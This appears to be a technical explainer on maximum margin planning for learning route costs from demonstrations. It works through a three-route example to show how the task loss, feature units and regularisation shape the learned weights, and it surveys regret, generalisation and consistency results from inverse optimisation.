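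The block-coordinate version picks one training example at random, calls the planner once, and updates only that example's contribution to the weights. It needs on the order of D²/(λε) planner calls to reach accuracy ε. With N training maps, the bound for cutting planes is N times as large. A subgradient method that updates after each example has nearly the same bound as the block-coordinate version, but it has no formula for the step size and no duality gap.

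Lacoste-Julien and colleagues compared the solvers on three tasks that did not involve a route planner: recognising handwriting, dividing sentences into phrases, and matching words between translated sentences. In most experiments, a block-coordinate version that averaged its weights over time reached the lowest objective. Its lead was greatest in the first few passes and with weak regularisation. On unseen data the advantage was less clear, and the subgradient method with averaged weights sometimes did slightly better despite having the worst objective.

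The block-coordinate algorithm also has no step that keeps the costs positive, which route planning requires. In the three-route example with λ = 0.09, its first step from zero gives weights of (1.41, −0.35). These weights give C exactly its margin of 6, but they make the cost of grass negative. A designer could project the weights after each step, but the formula would then no longer give the best θ. The subgradient method already includes projection.

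Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of planner calls. *A Multi-Plane Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Training Structural SVMs* stores the labels from earlier searches and reuses them when a new search would be slow. *Minding the Gaps for Block Frank-Wolfe Optimization of Structured SVMs* (2016) concentrates on the training examples with the largest duality gaps. *Flexible block-iterative analysis for the Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2024) covers updates to several examples in parallel. *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (2025) explains that this analysis also allows less frequent updates for examples with slow searches. That would suit a training set with both small and large maps. The FrankWolfe.jl library includes the block-coordinate algorithm and lets users choose the update order.

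Inverse optimisation, another approach, infers costs from an expert's decisions. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, give the example of learning from experienced drivers how costly it is to travel between customers. Their training objective is equivalent to that of a structured SVM in special cases. They minimise it with a form of mirror descent, which generalises the subgradient method by allowing other measures of distance between weight vectors. Their code is available in the Python package InvOpt.

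One standard form of mirror descent multiplies each weight by exp(−ηq), using that weight's entry of q, instead of subtracting ηq. In the three-route example, a step of size 0.1 from (1, 2) gives about (1.49, 1.81) instead of (1.4, 1.9). Weights that start positive stay positive, so if the features are non-negative, the ordinary costs can't become negative, although the augmented costs still can.

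## How does the choice of loss change the reward that is learned?

Every sound solver reaches the same weights for a given training objective, but that objective includes the task loss, which the designer chooses. Two designers with the same demonstrations and features can therefore learn different costs, and their robots can take different routes on a new map. The three-route example shows how this happens.

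### Solving the example for any loss

The demonstrated route E has four road cells and one grass cell, A has one and three, and C has eight and none. Suppose λ is low enough for every margin to hold without slack. If A's loss is L_A and C's loss is L_C, the road cost r and the grass cost g must satisfy

2g − 3r ≥ L_A and 4r − g ≥ L_C

Adding twice the second requirement to the first gives 5r ≥ L_A + 2L_C. Adding three times the second to four times the first gives 5g ≥ 4L_A + 3L_C. Both limits can hold with equality at once, so the shortest weight vector is

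r = (L_A + 2L_C)/5 and g = (4L_A + 3L_C)/5

and the grass-to-road ratio is

g/r = (4L_A + 3L_C)/(L_A + 2L_C)

When L_A is tiny compared with L_C, the ratio is close to 1.5, where E ties with A. When L_C is tiny compared with L_A, the ratio is close to 4, where E ties with C. Raising a route's loss therefore moves the weights away from the tie with that route. Positive losses can produce any ratio between 1.5 and 4, and the planner chooses E at exactly these ratios, so the demonstration determines the range and the losses determine the ratio within it.

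The table shows the formula's results for five losses. The full Hamming loss adds the cells of E that a route misses. The constant margin is the 0/1 loss. For the smoothed loss, we assume that A runs right beside E, so each of A's three off-route cells has a loss of 1/3, while C is far enough away for the full loss. The last row triples the loss of off-route grass cells.

| Loss | L_A | L_C | Weights (road, grass) | Grass-to-road ratio | Choice on the new map |
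|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | 1 | 6 | (2.6, 4.4) | 1.69 | grass |
| One-sided Hamming | 3 | 6 | (3, 6) | 2 | grass |
| Full Hamming | 7 | 9 | (5, 11) | 2.2 | road |
| Constant margin | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 1.4) | 2.33 | road |
| Triple loss on grass | 9 | 6 | (4.2, 10.8) | 2.57 | road |

On the new map in the last column, the robot can follow 13 road cells or cross 6 grass cells. Crossing the grass has the lower total cost when the ratio of grass cost to road cost per cell is below 13/6, or about 2.17. With the one-sided Hamming loss, the total cost is 36 for the grass and 39 for the road, so the robot crosses the grass. With a constant margin, the total is 8.4 for the grass and 7.8 for the road, so it stays on the road. Even the two Hamming losses lead to different routes, although both are sensible ways to count wrong cells.

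More demonstrations reduce the influence of the loss. Suppose the expert also demonstrates the earlier crossing, choosing two cells of grass over five cells of road well away from them. This narrows the consistent interval to between 1.5 and 2.5. With the matching losses for the rejected road, the five ratios become 1.67, 1.88, 2, 2 and 2.14, in the order of the table. All five are below 2.17, so the robot crosses the grass on the new map whichever loss the designer picked.

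### Training with no loss

If the loss is zero for every path, the formula gives r = g = 0, the useless zero vector. The hinge is then the demonstrated path's cost minus the cheapest path's cost. Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa describe this difference in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation* as a measure of how suboptimal the demonstrated choice is.

Researchers in inverse optimisation call this quantity the suboptimality loss and still use it, but they have to exclude the zero vector in some other way. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026), for example, keeps the weights non-negative and makes them sum to one. Under that rule, every road weight between 0.2 and 0.4 in the three-route example still has a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't distinguish between these useful answers.

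### A loss that centres the weights

The loss determines which point in the consistent set is learned, so a designer might want a loss that gives a point in the middle. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues define such a point, the incenter, as the direction in the set that is farthest in angle from the set's boundary.

To find it, write Δ = Fμ − Fμ_E for the difference in feature totals between an alternative and the demonstrated path. The two paths tie on the hyperplane w·Δ = 0, and the sine of the angle between w and that hyperplane is

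w·Δ / (‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

We want the smallest of these values to be as large as possible. The rescaling that turned the max-margin Markov network into a search for short weights works here too, and gives

minimise ‖w‖, subject to w·Δ ≥ ‖Δ‖ for every alternative

This is maximum margin planning without slack, with the distance between feature totals as the loss. In the example, the losses are √13 ≈ 3.61 for A and √17 ≈ 4.12 for C. The formula gives weights of about (2.37, 5.36), a ratio of 2.26. On a plot of grass cost against road cost, the consistent set is the wedge between the lines at 56.3 and 76.0 degrees from the road axis. The learned weights lie at 66.1 degrees, halfway between the two lines.

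Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also interpret the incenter as the cost vector that best withstands errors in the training data. The same reasoning helps compare other losses. Suppose errors in the feature maps cause an error in Δ. E still scores higher than an alternative unless the error in Δ has length at least w·Δ/‖w‖. In the example, this minimum length equals the alternative's loss divided by ‖w‖, because both margins hold with equality.

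With the one-sided Hamming loss, E stays ahead of A under any error shorter than 0.45 cells, and ahead of C under any error shorter than 0.89 cells. With a constant margin, both limits are 0.66 cells. With the incenter, they are 0.62 and 0.70 cells, each 17 per cent of the length of the difference between E and that route. A constant margin therefore suits errors that are about equally large for all routes, and the incenter suits errors that grow with the difference between routes, so choosing either one assumes something about where the mistakes will be.

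The incenter is also hard to use for planning because ‖Δ‖ is not a sum over steps, so an ordinary planner can't find the worst violation in one call. An alternative is the circumcenter, which minimises the largest angle to any consistent weight vector. With two weights, the incenter and circumcenter are the same bisector, but with more weights they can differ. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that finding that largest angle is NP-hard in general.

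To handle data that no single cost vector fits, they add slack and allow any distance d between decisions. They call the result the augmented suboptimality loss. In the notation used here, it is

max over μ of [w·(Fμ_E − Fμ) + d(μ_E, μ)]

which is the structured hinge loss with d as the task loss. They state that learning with it is equivalent to maximum margin planning when d is the Hamming distance, the penalty on the weights is the Euclidean norm, and the features are linear in the decision. Hamming distance is only one case, since the 2006 method accepts any loss that adds up over state-action pairs.

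### Does the central choice work better?

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested their methods on simulated experts whose true costs they knew. In the first experiment, each expert made six yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy a product, under four constraints, such as a budget. For each of ten random cost vectors, they generated 100 decisions for training and 100 for testing. The incenter matched the true costs and the test decisions clearly better than an arbitrary consistent vector did, and also better than the circumcenter. Two variants that use ellipsoidal cones instead of circular ones were about as accurate but took 915 and 1,345 seconds to run, compared with 98 for the incenter.

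The second experiment had ten choices and eight constraints, and added random noise to the expert's costs before each training decision. The augmented loss did better than the plain suboptimality loss and took nearly the same time (241 seconds versus 230). This is fairly direct evidence that a nonzero task loss helps, although the two methods also differed in how they avoided the zero vector.

A third experiment, with six yes-or-no choices and six continuous quantities, compared two versions of the distance. The version that covered only the yes-or-no choices took 694 seconds. The version that covered both kinds took 7,060 seconds and was only slightly more accurate.

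These results are weaker evidence about route planning than the equivalence might suggest. For yes-or-no choices, the experiments used the straight-line distance between vectors of zeros and ones, which is the square root of the Hamming distance, so they did not test the Hamming loss itself. The true costs were also drawn uniformly at random. A central guess works well when the true costs are equally likely to be anywhere in the consistent set, but a real expert's preferences may well be near the edge of that set.

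### Making the loss larger

With margin rescaling, tripling the loss makes mistakes count less in training, although a designer might expect them to count more. By the same calculation as for a smaller loss, multiplying the loss by η changes the planner's choices in the same way as multiplying λ by η. Larger margins need longer weights, and the penalty grows with the square of their length while the hinge grows only in proportion to it.

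The table shows the effect in the three-route example with the one-sided Hamming loss and λ = 0.09.

| Loss multiplied by | Weights (road, grass) | Grass-to-road ratio | Planner's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.6) | 2 | E |
| 1 | (3, 6) | 2 | E |
| 3 | (3.96, 6.24) | 1.58 | E |
| 10 | (6.49, 5.15) | 0.79 | A |

In 2005, Tsochantaridis and colleagues described this sensitivity as a drawback of margin rescaling, because the designer has to calibrate the scale of the loss against the scale of the features. With slack rescaling, multiplying the loss by η and dividing C by η leaves the optimal weights unchanged. A larger loss therefore does strengthen the fit to the demonstrations, as a larger C would.

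In practice the problem is modest, because a designer has to tune λ anyway, and doing so also corrects for a loss that is too large or too small. This correction fails only if the program also imposes a fixed minimum cost. The version that Ratliff and colleagues ran in 2006 avoids the problem because it squares each hinge. Both terms of the objective then grow by a factor of η², so a larger loss lengthens the weight vector without changing its direction.

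### Routes that the planner would never choose

Tsochantaridis and colleagues' other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a label with a very high loss can determine the slack even when its cost is far from competitive, because a label's required margin grows with its loss.

Suppose the example has another route, F, with 30 road cells, of which only the last is on E. At w = (1, 2), F costs 30 and E costs 6. F's loss is 29, but it costs only 24 more than E, so its margin falls short by 5, compared with 4 for C and 2 for A. The next weight update therefore compares E with F, even though F costs five times as much. Under slack rescaling, A, C and F would add no slack, because each costs at least 1 more than E at these weights.

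F stops mattering once the weights grow. At w = (3, 6), it costs 72 more than E, far above the required margin of 29. With an additive loss, a long detour accumulates cost and loss in the same cells, so it tends to meet its margin once the cost of those cells is high enough. The criticism is stronger when heavy regularisation keeps the weights small, or when the loss grows faster than the learned cost can.

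Foothold prediction offers an example of the second problem. For the four-legged robot described earlier, Ratliff and colleagues used the loss

1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from the expert's foothold and σ is a constant that the designer sets. The loss is 0.39 at a distance of σ and 0.99 at 3σ, and it never exceeds 1. A foothold on the far side of the search area thus needs hardly more margin than one a moderate distance away.

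In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues replaced this with d²/2σ², which is 4.5 at 3σ and 50 at 10σ. They write that the earlier system needed a loss between 0 and 1 to generalise well. The later system could use the simpler loss because it learned the logarithm of the cost, which allows much larger cost differences between footholds. They give no error rates for this comparison, but the comparison suggests that far-off labels can do harm and that the right loss depends on which costs the learner can represent.

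### Smoothing the loss around the route

Robotics researchers often use a similar formula for paths. For outdoor navigation, Ratliff and colleagues describe a penalty of 1 − exp(−d²/σ²) for each cell, where d is now the distance to the nearest cell of the demonstrated path. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the penalty would be negative.) If σ is about 1.6 cells, a cell next to the path has a loss of about 1/3, and one four cells away has a loss of nearly 1. Their formula averages this penalty over the path, so a path's loss never exceeds 1. If training subtracts the penalty as an ordinary loss field, without dividing by the path's length, the total can still grow on longer paths.

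The loss is smoothed because people don't draw routes with single-cell precision. Suppose a route D runs right beside E over almost identical ground, with five road cells and one grass cell, and shares only the last cell with E. D costs just one road cell more than E, but its one-sided Hamming loss is 5. A road cell must then cost at least 5, which changes the learned weights from (3, 6) to (5, 9) and the ratio from 2 to 1.8. The relative cost of grass has changed because of a route that the expert might have been just as happy to draw. With the smoothed loss, D needs a margin of only 5/3, which the weights (2.6, 4.4) already provide, so D doesn't change them.

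But routes that are close on the map can differ in quality. Smoothing also cuts A's loss from 3 to 1 because A is close to E, although A goes over grass where E mostly follows the road. The learned ratio therefore falls to 1.69, not far above the ratio at which the planner would take A. The loss works best when routes with a low loss also have similar features. Where the ground changes abruptly, such as at the edge of a ravine, a wide σ would give a low loss to mistakes that matter.

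In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff and colleagues report that smoothing worked somewhat better than counting cells, but give no figures. Smoothing became their usual choice, and they recommend it particularly when the demonstrations are noisy.

### The units of the features

The weights depend on the units of the features as well as on the loss, because the penalty on ‖w‖² depends on those units. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) criticise Abbeel and Ng's method for a similar dependence, which they argue requires the designer to know even the correct scales of the features.

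Changing the units of a feature can change the learned reward even when the map, demonstration, loss and λ stay the same. With the one-sided Hamming loss and λ = 1, the learned weights were about (0.62, 0.45) and the planner wrongly returned A. If each cell is ten metres wide and the designer records grass in metres but still counts road in cells, the best weights become 1.60 per road cell and 0.274 per metre of grass, or 2.74 per grass cell. The grass-to-road weight ratio per cell rises from 0.72 to 1.71, and the planner returns E.

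When λ is low enough for every margin to hold, this change of units doesn't affect the one-sided Hamming solution. The two margin requirements determine both costs, so the penalty has no effect. A real system may have dozens of features and fewer requirements that hold with equality, and then the units matter. They also affect the incenter, the "middle" of the consistent set, because ‖Δ‖ depends on them. Measuring grass in metres changes the incenter's ratio from 2.26 to 2.71.

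Neu and Szepesvári's remedy is the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. If the steps are very small, converting a feature from cells to metres then does not change the sequence of policies. They apply the natural gradient to a different objective, the squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. In two artificial test problems, they found this method more reliable and efficient than some earlier ones.

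*Learning to Search* describes a related correction for maximum margin planning, which multiplies each update by the inverse of a matrix that measures how large the features are along the demonstrated and loss-augmented paths. If a feature's values grow tenfold, its entry in the subgradient also grows tenfold, but its matrix entry grows a hundredfold. The weight therefore changes by a tenth as much, and the cost changes by the same amount as before. This correction would not be enough if the objective still penalised ‖w‖², because the minimum would depend on the features' units. Ratliff and colleagues had already left that penalty out to simplify the optimisation, and they rely on stopping early to keep the costs simple.

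### Using the loss to add prior knowledge

Designers can also use the loss to add prior knowledge about choices that the demonstrations leave open. For instance, tripling the loss on grass raises the ratio from 2 to 2.57, so the robot leaves the road less readily. However large the loss on grass becomes, the ratio stays below 4 as long as the margins hold, because above 4 the planner would no longer reproduce the demonstration.

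Constraining the weights is a blunter way to change the learned reward. Ratliff and colleagues give the example of requiring one kind of ground to cost at least twice as much as another. If grass must cost at least twice as much as road, the smoothed loss gives weights of 3 for road and 6 for grass, instead of 2.6 and 4.4. If grass had to cost at least five times as much, the constraint would override the demonstration, and the planner would take C.

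A loss field assigns a loss to each cell, but the learner can adjust only the feature weights, which apply to every map. Suppose the designer triples the loss on A's three grass cells because there is an old well among them. If no feature records the well, the learner can raise A's cost relative to E's only by changing the costs of grass and road. Their ratio becomes 2.57 on every map, including those without wells. Knowledge about a particular hazard therefore belongs in a new feature, and the loss is better suited to general judgements about which mistakes are serious.

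The loss can also identify alternatives that are equally good. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues trained a three-fingered robotic hand to choose among 2,496 grasps. Because the hand is symmetrical, two very different settings can put fingertips in the same places. Their loss is the smallest total distance between the predicted fingertips and the expert's, over all ways of pairing them. Physically similar grasps then need little margin between them, even if their settings look unrelated. These grasps also tend to have similar features, so a loss that treated them as very different would require cost differences that the learner could hardly produce.

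### Are the learned weights the expert's true costs?

The learned weights are generally not the expert's true weights. In the three-route example, five reasonable losses applied to one demonstration gave five different grass-to-road ratios, all of which reproduce the expert's route. The demonstration shows only that the ratio lies between 1.5 and 4, assuming the expert was minimising a weighted sum of these two features. The overall size of the weights is even less informative. The weight on grass is 1.4 with a constant margin and 11 with the full Hamming loss because the margins are in different units, and neither number measures how strongly the expert dislikes grass.

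Neu and Szepesvári call recovering an expert's reward function an ill-posed problem. It is harder still when the expert doesn't choose optimally. Kitaoka notes that trying to explain such choices as optimal produces compromise weights, which may not match any goal the expert had.

The simulations of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues best support a more literal reading, because the learned costs came closer to the true ones as the number of examples grew. However, the simulated experts minimised a linear cost, and the learner was given all the relevant features. The constraints also varied from one decision to the next, which helps narrow the consistent set. A designer with many varied maps and a complete list of features can reasonably treat the ratios as estimates of the expert's preferences, but not the overall scale.

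With fewer maps, a practical check is to retrain with several losses and trust only the conclusions that stay the same. In the example, all five losses give grass a cost at least one and a half times that of road. The weights also have to reproduce the demonstrations before anyone interprets them. With the one-sided Hamming loss, λ = 1 and both features counted in cells, grass gets a lower cost than road, although the expert's route is consistent only with grass having the higher cost.

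## What can be proved about new maps and inconsistent demonstrations?

The hinge limits the task loss on the training maps, but a robot must also drive on other maps. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues proved a guarantee for a learner that receives new maps one at a time. In each round, the learner receives a map, plans a path with its current weights, and then receives the demonstrated path. It takes one subgradient step on that map's hinge plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², with a step size of 1/(λt) in round t. The maps can come from any source and in any order.

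The theorem assumes that every state's feature vector has length at most 1, and that a single weight vector w* meets every margin on every map without slack. After T maps, the total task loss of the planned paths is then at most

(1/λ)(1 + ln T) + Tλ‖w*‖²

The task loss on each map is at most the hinge loss. Each round's objective curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, so with shrinking step sizes, the learner's total objective over T rounds exceeds that of any fixed weights by at most a constant multiple of (1 + ln T)/λ. The hinge loss is zero for the weights w*, so their total consists only of the penalty.

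Ratliff and colleagues then set λ = √(1 + ln T) / (‖w*‖√T), which makes the two terms equal, and print the result as

‖w*‖ √(T(1 + ln T))

The total loss therefore grows more slowly than the number of maps, so the average loss per map tends to zero. Setting λ this way requires knowing T and ‖w*‖ in advance.

The printed result is too small by a factor of two, because each of the two equal terms already equals that result. Ratliff and colleagues repeat both formulas in their 2007 paper. The error makes little difference because it doesn't affect how the bound grows.

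A more serious problem is that short feature vectors don't guarantee short subgradients. A subgradient is a difference in feature totals, which can grow with the length of the paths. In the three-route example, every cell has a feature vector of length 1, but E's totals minus C's are (−4, 1), which has length √17, or about 4.1. With routes ten times as long, it would be about 41. If G is the greatest length of a subgradient, a standard analysis with a suitable λ gives a bound of

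G‖w*‖ √(T(1 + ln T))

For weights of (3, 6) and G = 4.1, the bound on total loss is about 655 after 100 maps. A learner that took route C every time would lose only 600, so the bound is not yet informative. After 10,000 maps, it limits the average loss to about 0.9 cells per map.

Ratliff and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the policy. That is true if the designer keeps the feature totals bounded, for example by dividing each hinge by the length of the demonstrated path, as they did in their experiments. With that division, the bound applies to the loss per demonstrated cell, as long as the planner's paths aren't much longer than the expert's.

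If no weights meet every margin, the 2007 version adds the total hinge loss of any chosen weights w* to the bound. In the long run, the learner's average loss is at most the average hinge loss of the best fixed weights. This guarantee is weak when even the best weights have a high hinge loss, as they do when people give conflicting demonstrations.

### Why the margin should grow with the loss

Ratliff and colleagues remark that a 0/1 margin would give a much weaker bound that depends on the size of the domain. With a margin of 1 for every alternative, the hinge bounds only the number of wrong paths. To bound the number of wrong cells, we have to assume that every wrong path has the highest possible loss, L_max.

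The weight vector for a constant margin is shorter, which partly makes up for this. In the three-route example, it is (0.6, 1.4), with length 1.52, while the vector for the loss-scaled margin is (3, 6), with length 6.71. Multiplying 1.52 by the maximum loss of 6 gives 9.14, so the bound on wrong cells is still 36 per cent higher than with the loss-scaled margin.

Suppose we take the shortest weights that give every alternative a margin of at least 1 and multiply them by L_max, the largest loss. Every alternative then has a margin of at least L_max, which is at least its loss. The shortest weights for the loss-scaled margin are therefore at most L_max times as long as the shortest weights for the constant margin, and usually shorter than that.

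### When the maps are random draws

If all the maps are independent draws from the same source, we can say something stronger about a single new map. Ratliff and colleagues' 2007 paper bounds the expected loss of the average of all the weight vectors used in training. With probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is at most the average hinge during training plus √((2/T) ln(1/δ)), where T is the number of training maps. For losses between 0 and 1, 1,000 maps and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.08.

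Taskar and colleagues had proved a similar result for max-margin Markov networks in 2003. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected share of wrong labels on a new example is at most the training error plus

√( (K/m) [ (R²‖w‖²q²/γ²)(ln m + ln l + ln q + ln k) + ln(1/δ) ] )

Here m is the number of training examples, l the number of labels in each, k the number of values a label can take, q the largest number of links at any label, and R the maximum length of a link's feature vector. K is an unspecified constant. The training error is the worst that could result if each labelling's score shifted by up to γ for every wrong label. Raising γ shrinks the second term but increases the first.

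The bound depends on the number of labels only through its logarithm, whereas an earlier bound by Collins grew in proportion to that number. Going from 8-letter to 80-letter words adds just 2.3 to the sum of logarithms. The theorem doesn't directly cover routes, because it lets each label take any value, while the cells of a route have to connect.

### If the expert really has a linear cost

The 2006 theorem assumes that some weights make every demonstrated path the lowest-cost path by its full margin, whereas the 2007 version and the 2003 bound also allow demonstrations that no weights can explain. Researchers in inverse optimisation assume that the expert minimises a linear cost, usually without requiring a margin, and they have recently proved much stronger results. In their version of the online problem, the expert has fixed weights w_E and always takes a path with the lowest cost under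 them. The learner's regret is the total extra cost of its own paths under w_E. Unlike the task loss, regret doesn't penalise a different path that has the same cost under w_E.

Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, cite maximum margin planning as an online method whose prediction error over T rounds grows as √T. They proved the first regret bound that is logarithmic in T, of order d⁴ ln T for d features. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, matched the best such bound, d ln T, with a method whose computation per round doesn't grow with T.

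Regret can grow this slowly because an optimal expert's choices reveal a lot about the expert's weights. Let δ be the planned path's feature totals minus the demonstrated path's. The planned path has the lowest cost under the learner's weights, so w·δ ≤ 0, and the demonstrated path has the lowest cost under the expert's, so w_E·δ ≥ 0. From each wrong plan, the learner can therefore tell which side of a hyperplane the expert's weights are on, and its own weights are on the other side or on the hyperplane.

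A 2021 bound by Gollapudi and colleagues already held for arbitrary sets of options without any dependence on T, but it grew exponentially with d. Dewasurendra proved the first such bound that is polynomial in d, in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026). The regret is of order d, but the work per round grows exponentially with d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, then achieved the same order with one planner call and about d² operations per map. An AI system found their main proof from a single prompt, and the researchers verified it. If v is δ scaled to length 1, the method computes s = √(v·H⁻¹v) and then updates

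H ← H + (τ/s) vvᵀ

w ← w + αH⁻¹v

where α and τ are constants and the matrix H starts as the identity. Unlike the subgradient method, this takes smaller steps in directions that earlier mistakes have already covered, which H records.

To see why the regret stays finite, let r = (w_E − w)·v. If feature totals have length at most 1, a round adds at most 2r to the regret. Each update lowers the squared distance between w and w_E, as measured by H, by at least αr − α²s². The trace of H^(−1/2) starts at d, can't go below zero, and falls by at least τs²/4 with each update, so the s² terms sum to at most 4d/τ. This also bounds the sum of the r terms. If w_E also has length at most 1, the constants in the proof give a total regret below 21d, however many maps there are.

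*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the order of the regret bound to √d, which is the best possible. But the constant in the paper is 2²¹, so this bound is lower than 21d only with more than about ten billion features.

Real experts are seldom exactly optimal. Cai and colleagues' bound still holds if each demonstrated path costs no more under w_E than the learner's path, with regret now measured against the demonstrated path. A later paper, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026), gives a bound of order √d + d^(1/4)√D, where D is the total extra cost of the expert's paths over optimal ones. If this extra cost is the same small amount on every map, D grows in proportion to T, but the learner's average regret relative to the expert still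 tends to zero.

### Finitely many mistakes

A positive margin can limit the number of wrong plans as well as their cost. The perceptron gives a simple proof. Start with w = 0 and add δ to the weights after every wrong plan. Suppose some weights w* make every alternative cost at least 1 more than the demonstrated path. Then w*·w is at least K after K mistakes. Because w·δ ≤ 0, each update adds at most G² to ‖w‖², where G is now the greatest length of δ, so ‖w‖ is at most G√K. Since w*·w can't exceed ‖w*‖‖w‖,

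K ≤ G²‖w*‖²

In the three-route example, G² = 17 and the weights (0.6, 1.4) have a squared length of 2.32. A learner therefore makes at most 39 mistakes on any number of such maps, as long as its planner can handle all the weights it passes through while learning, some of which may be negative. The 2006 theorem also assumes that some weights meet every margin, but its bound grows with the length of the sequence, so it is far from the best possible for long sequences.

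Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves finite limits on both mistakes and regret for gradient descent and two faster methods. The learner is updated only in rounds with a mistake, and only those rounds are counted. The proof requires that the expert's choice is unique and that some weights separate it from every alternative by a fixed amount. Such weights always exist in integer linear programs with a unique solution, provided the decisions have a limited range. For the faster methods, the regret is of order d², apart from factors that depend on that range.

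Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, return to random maps, again with an expert who is always optimal. Suppose the learner uses a convex rule to pick one weight vector from those that fit all T demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − β, the chance that the expert's path is not among the cheapest on a new map is at most

(2/T)(d + ln(1/β))

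once T exceeds 2(d + ln(1/β)). With ten features, 1,000 maps and β = 0.05, this is 2.6 per cent. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order d/T.

The proof by Fatemi and colleagues treats each map as a random convex constraint on the weights. The margin requirements of maximum margin planning are also convex constraints, so when they can be met without slack on every map, the same argument bounds the probability that a new map will violate one. Fatemi and colleagues use the incenter to get a stronger guarantee, which rules out ties between the expert's path and others.

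| Result | Assumption about demonstrations | Maps | What it limits | Dependence on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratliff and colleagues, 2006 | some weights meet every loss-scaled margin | any sequence | total task loss | grows as √(T ln T) |
| Sakaue and colleagues | expert minimises a linear cost | any sequence | total extra cost | grows as ln T |
| Cai and colleagues | expert does at least as well as the learner | any sequence | total extra cost | none |
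| Kitaoka | unique choice and a fixed margin | any sequence | number of mistakes and extra cost | none |
| Fatemi and colleagues | expert minimises a linear cost | random draws | chance of a mistake on a new map | shrinks as 1/T |

### When people disagree

A group of people may not share one set of weights. Suppose a map has three separate routes of n cells each, and 40 per cent of people take the first, 30 per cent the second and 30 per cent the third. The one-sided Hamming loss between any two routes is n. The planner should choose the first route because its expected loss is 0.6n, compared with 0.7n for each of the others.

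We assume that the features allow any costs for the three routes. If all three costs are equal, the hinge loss is n whichever route a person demonstrates. We then lower the popular route's cost by t, where t is at most n.

| Demonstrated route | Share of people | Hinge, equal costs | Hinge, popular route cheaper by t |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | n | n − t |
| Second | 30% | n | n + t |
| Third | 30% | n | n + t |
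| Average | | n | n + 0.2t |

The change helps 40 per cent of the demonstrations and hurts 60 per cent by the same amount, so the average hinge rises. Lowering the cost of another route raises it even more. Training therefore assigns the routes equal costs, and more data with the same shares won't change this. If this is the only map, any positive λ makes the zero vector the best solution, and the planner's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

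If 60 per cent of people took the first route, the average hinge would be n − 0.2t, and training would give that route the lower cost, as it would for any share above one half.

### Which losses avoid the problem?

Statisticians call a training objective consistent if, with unlimited data and complete freedom in the scores, minimising it also minimises the expected task loss, whatever the mix of labels. In *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach prove that the structured hinge is consistent only for a narrow class of losses. With more than two labels, a symmetric loss must be a distance, and any three labels must have a midpoint z, which may be one of the three, such that

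L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂)

and likewise for the other two pairs. For the three routes, z would have to be at a distance of n/2 from each, and no such route exists. If the labels were arbitrary sets of cells, we could take the cells that appear on at least two of the three routes as the midpoint under the full Hamming loss. But for separate routes that set is empty, and an empty set isn't a path.

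The condition is necessary, but nobody has shown that it is always sufficient. The theorem establishes consistency when the loss is the distance between labels along the branches of a tree. The simplest such tree is a line. Suppose the three routes run side by side and the loss is the number of lanes between them. If 40 per cent of drivers take the left route, 30 per cent the middle and 30 per cent the right, the middle route has the lowest expected loss, 0.7. The average hinge loss is 1.7 when all three routes have the same cost and 1.4 when the middle route's cost is 1 lower than the others', so training now selects the middle route.

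The usual smoothed loss, 1 − exp(−d²/σ²), doesn't have this property. If the loss is 1/3 one cell away, it is 0.80 two cells away, which is more than twice as much, so it violates the triangle inequality and isn't even a distance.

When the loss is a distance, minimising the hinge loss provably leads to the right choice if at least half of people choose the same label. Max-margin training is therefore reasonable when most people agree on the path for each map. For noisier demonstrations, probabilistic models are the usual alternative.

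### Correcting the hinge

Nowak-Vila and his co-authors also propose a corrected loss. The ordinary hinge loss would have the same value if it searched over all mixtures of labels, since no mixture is worse than the worst single label. The corrected loss searches only the mixtures for which the demonstrated label would be the best prediction. In the three-route population, these are the mixtures in which no other route has a higher share than the demonstrated one.

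With equal costs, the worst permitted mixture is one third of each route, so the corrected loss is 2n/3. Lowering the popular route's cost by t reduces the average loss to 2n/3 − t/15 until t = n, where it reaches its minimum of 0.6n. Beyond that, the loss rises. Training now gives the popular route the lowest cost, and the minimum loss equals that route's expected task loss.

The corrected loss can be smaller than the task loss of the route the planner chooses. With equal costs, the planner may choose a route with a task loss of n when the corrected loss is only 2n/3, so a small training loss no longer guarantees a good path in the same way. An ordinary planner also can't search over the restricted mixtures, because every other route adds a condition. Even the corrected loss is inconsistent for some task losses. Another version adds a second optimisation inside the first and is always consistent,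 but it is harder to compute.

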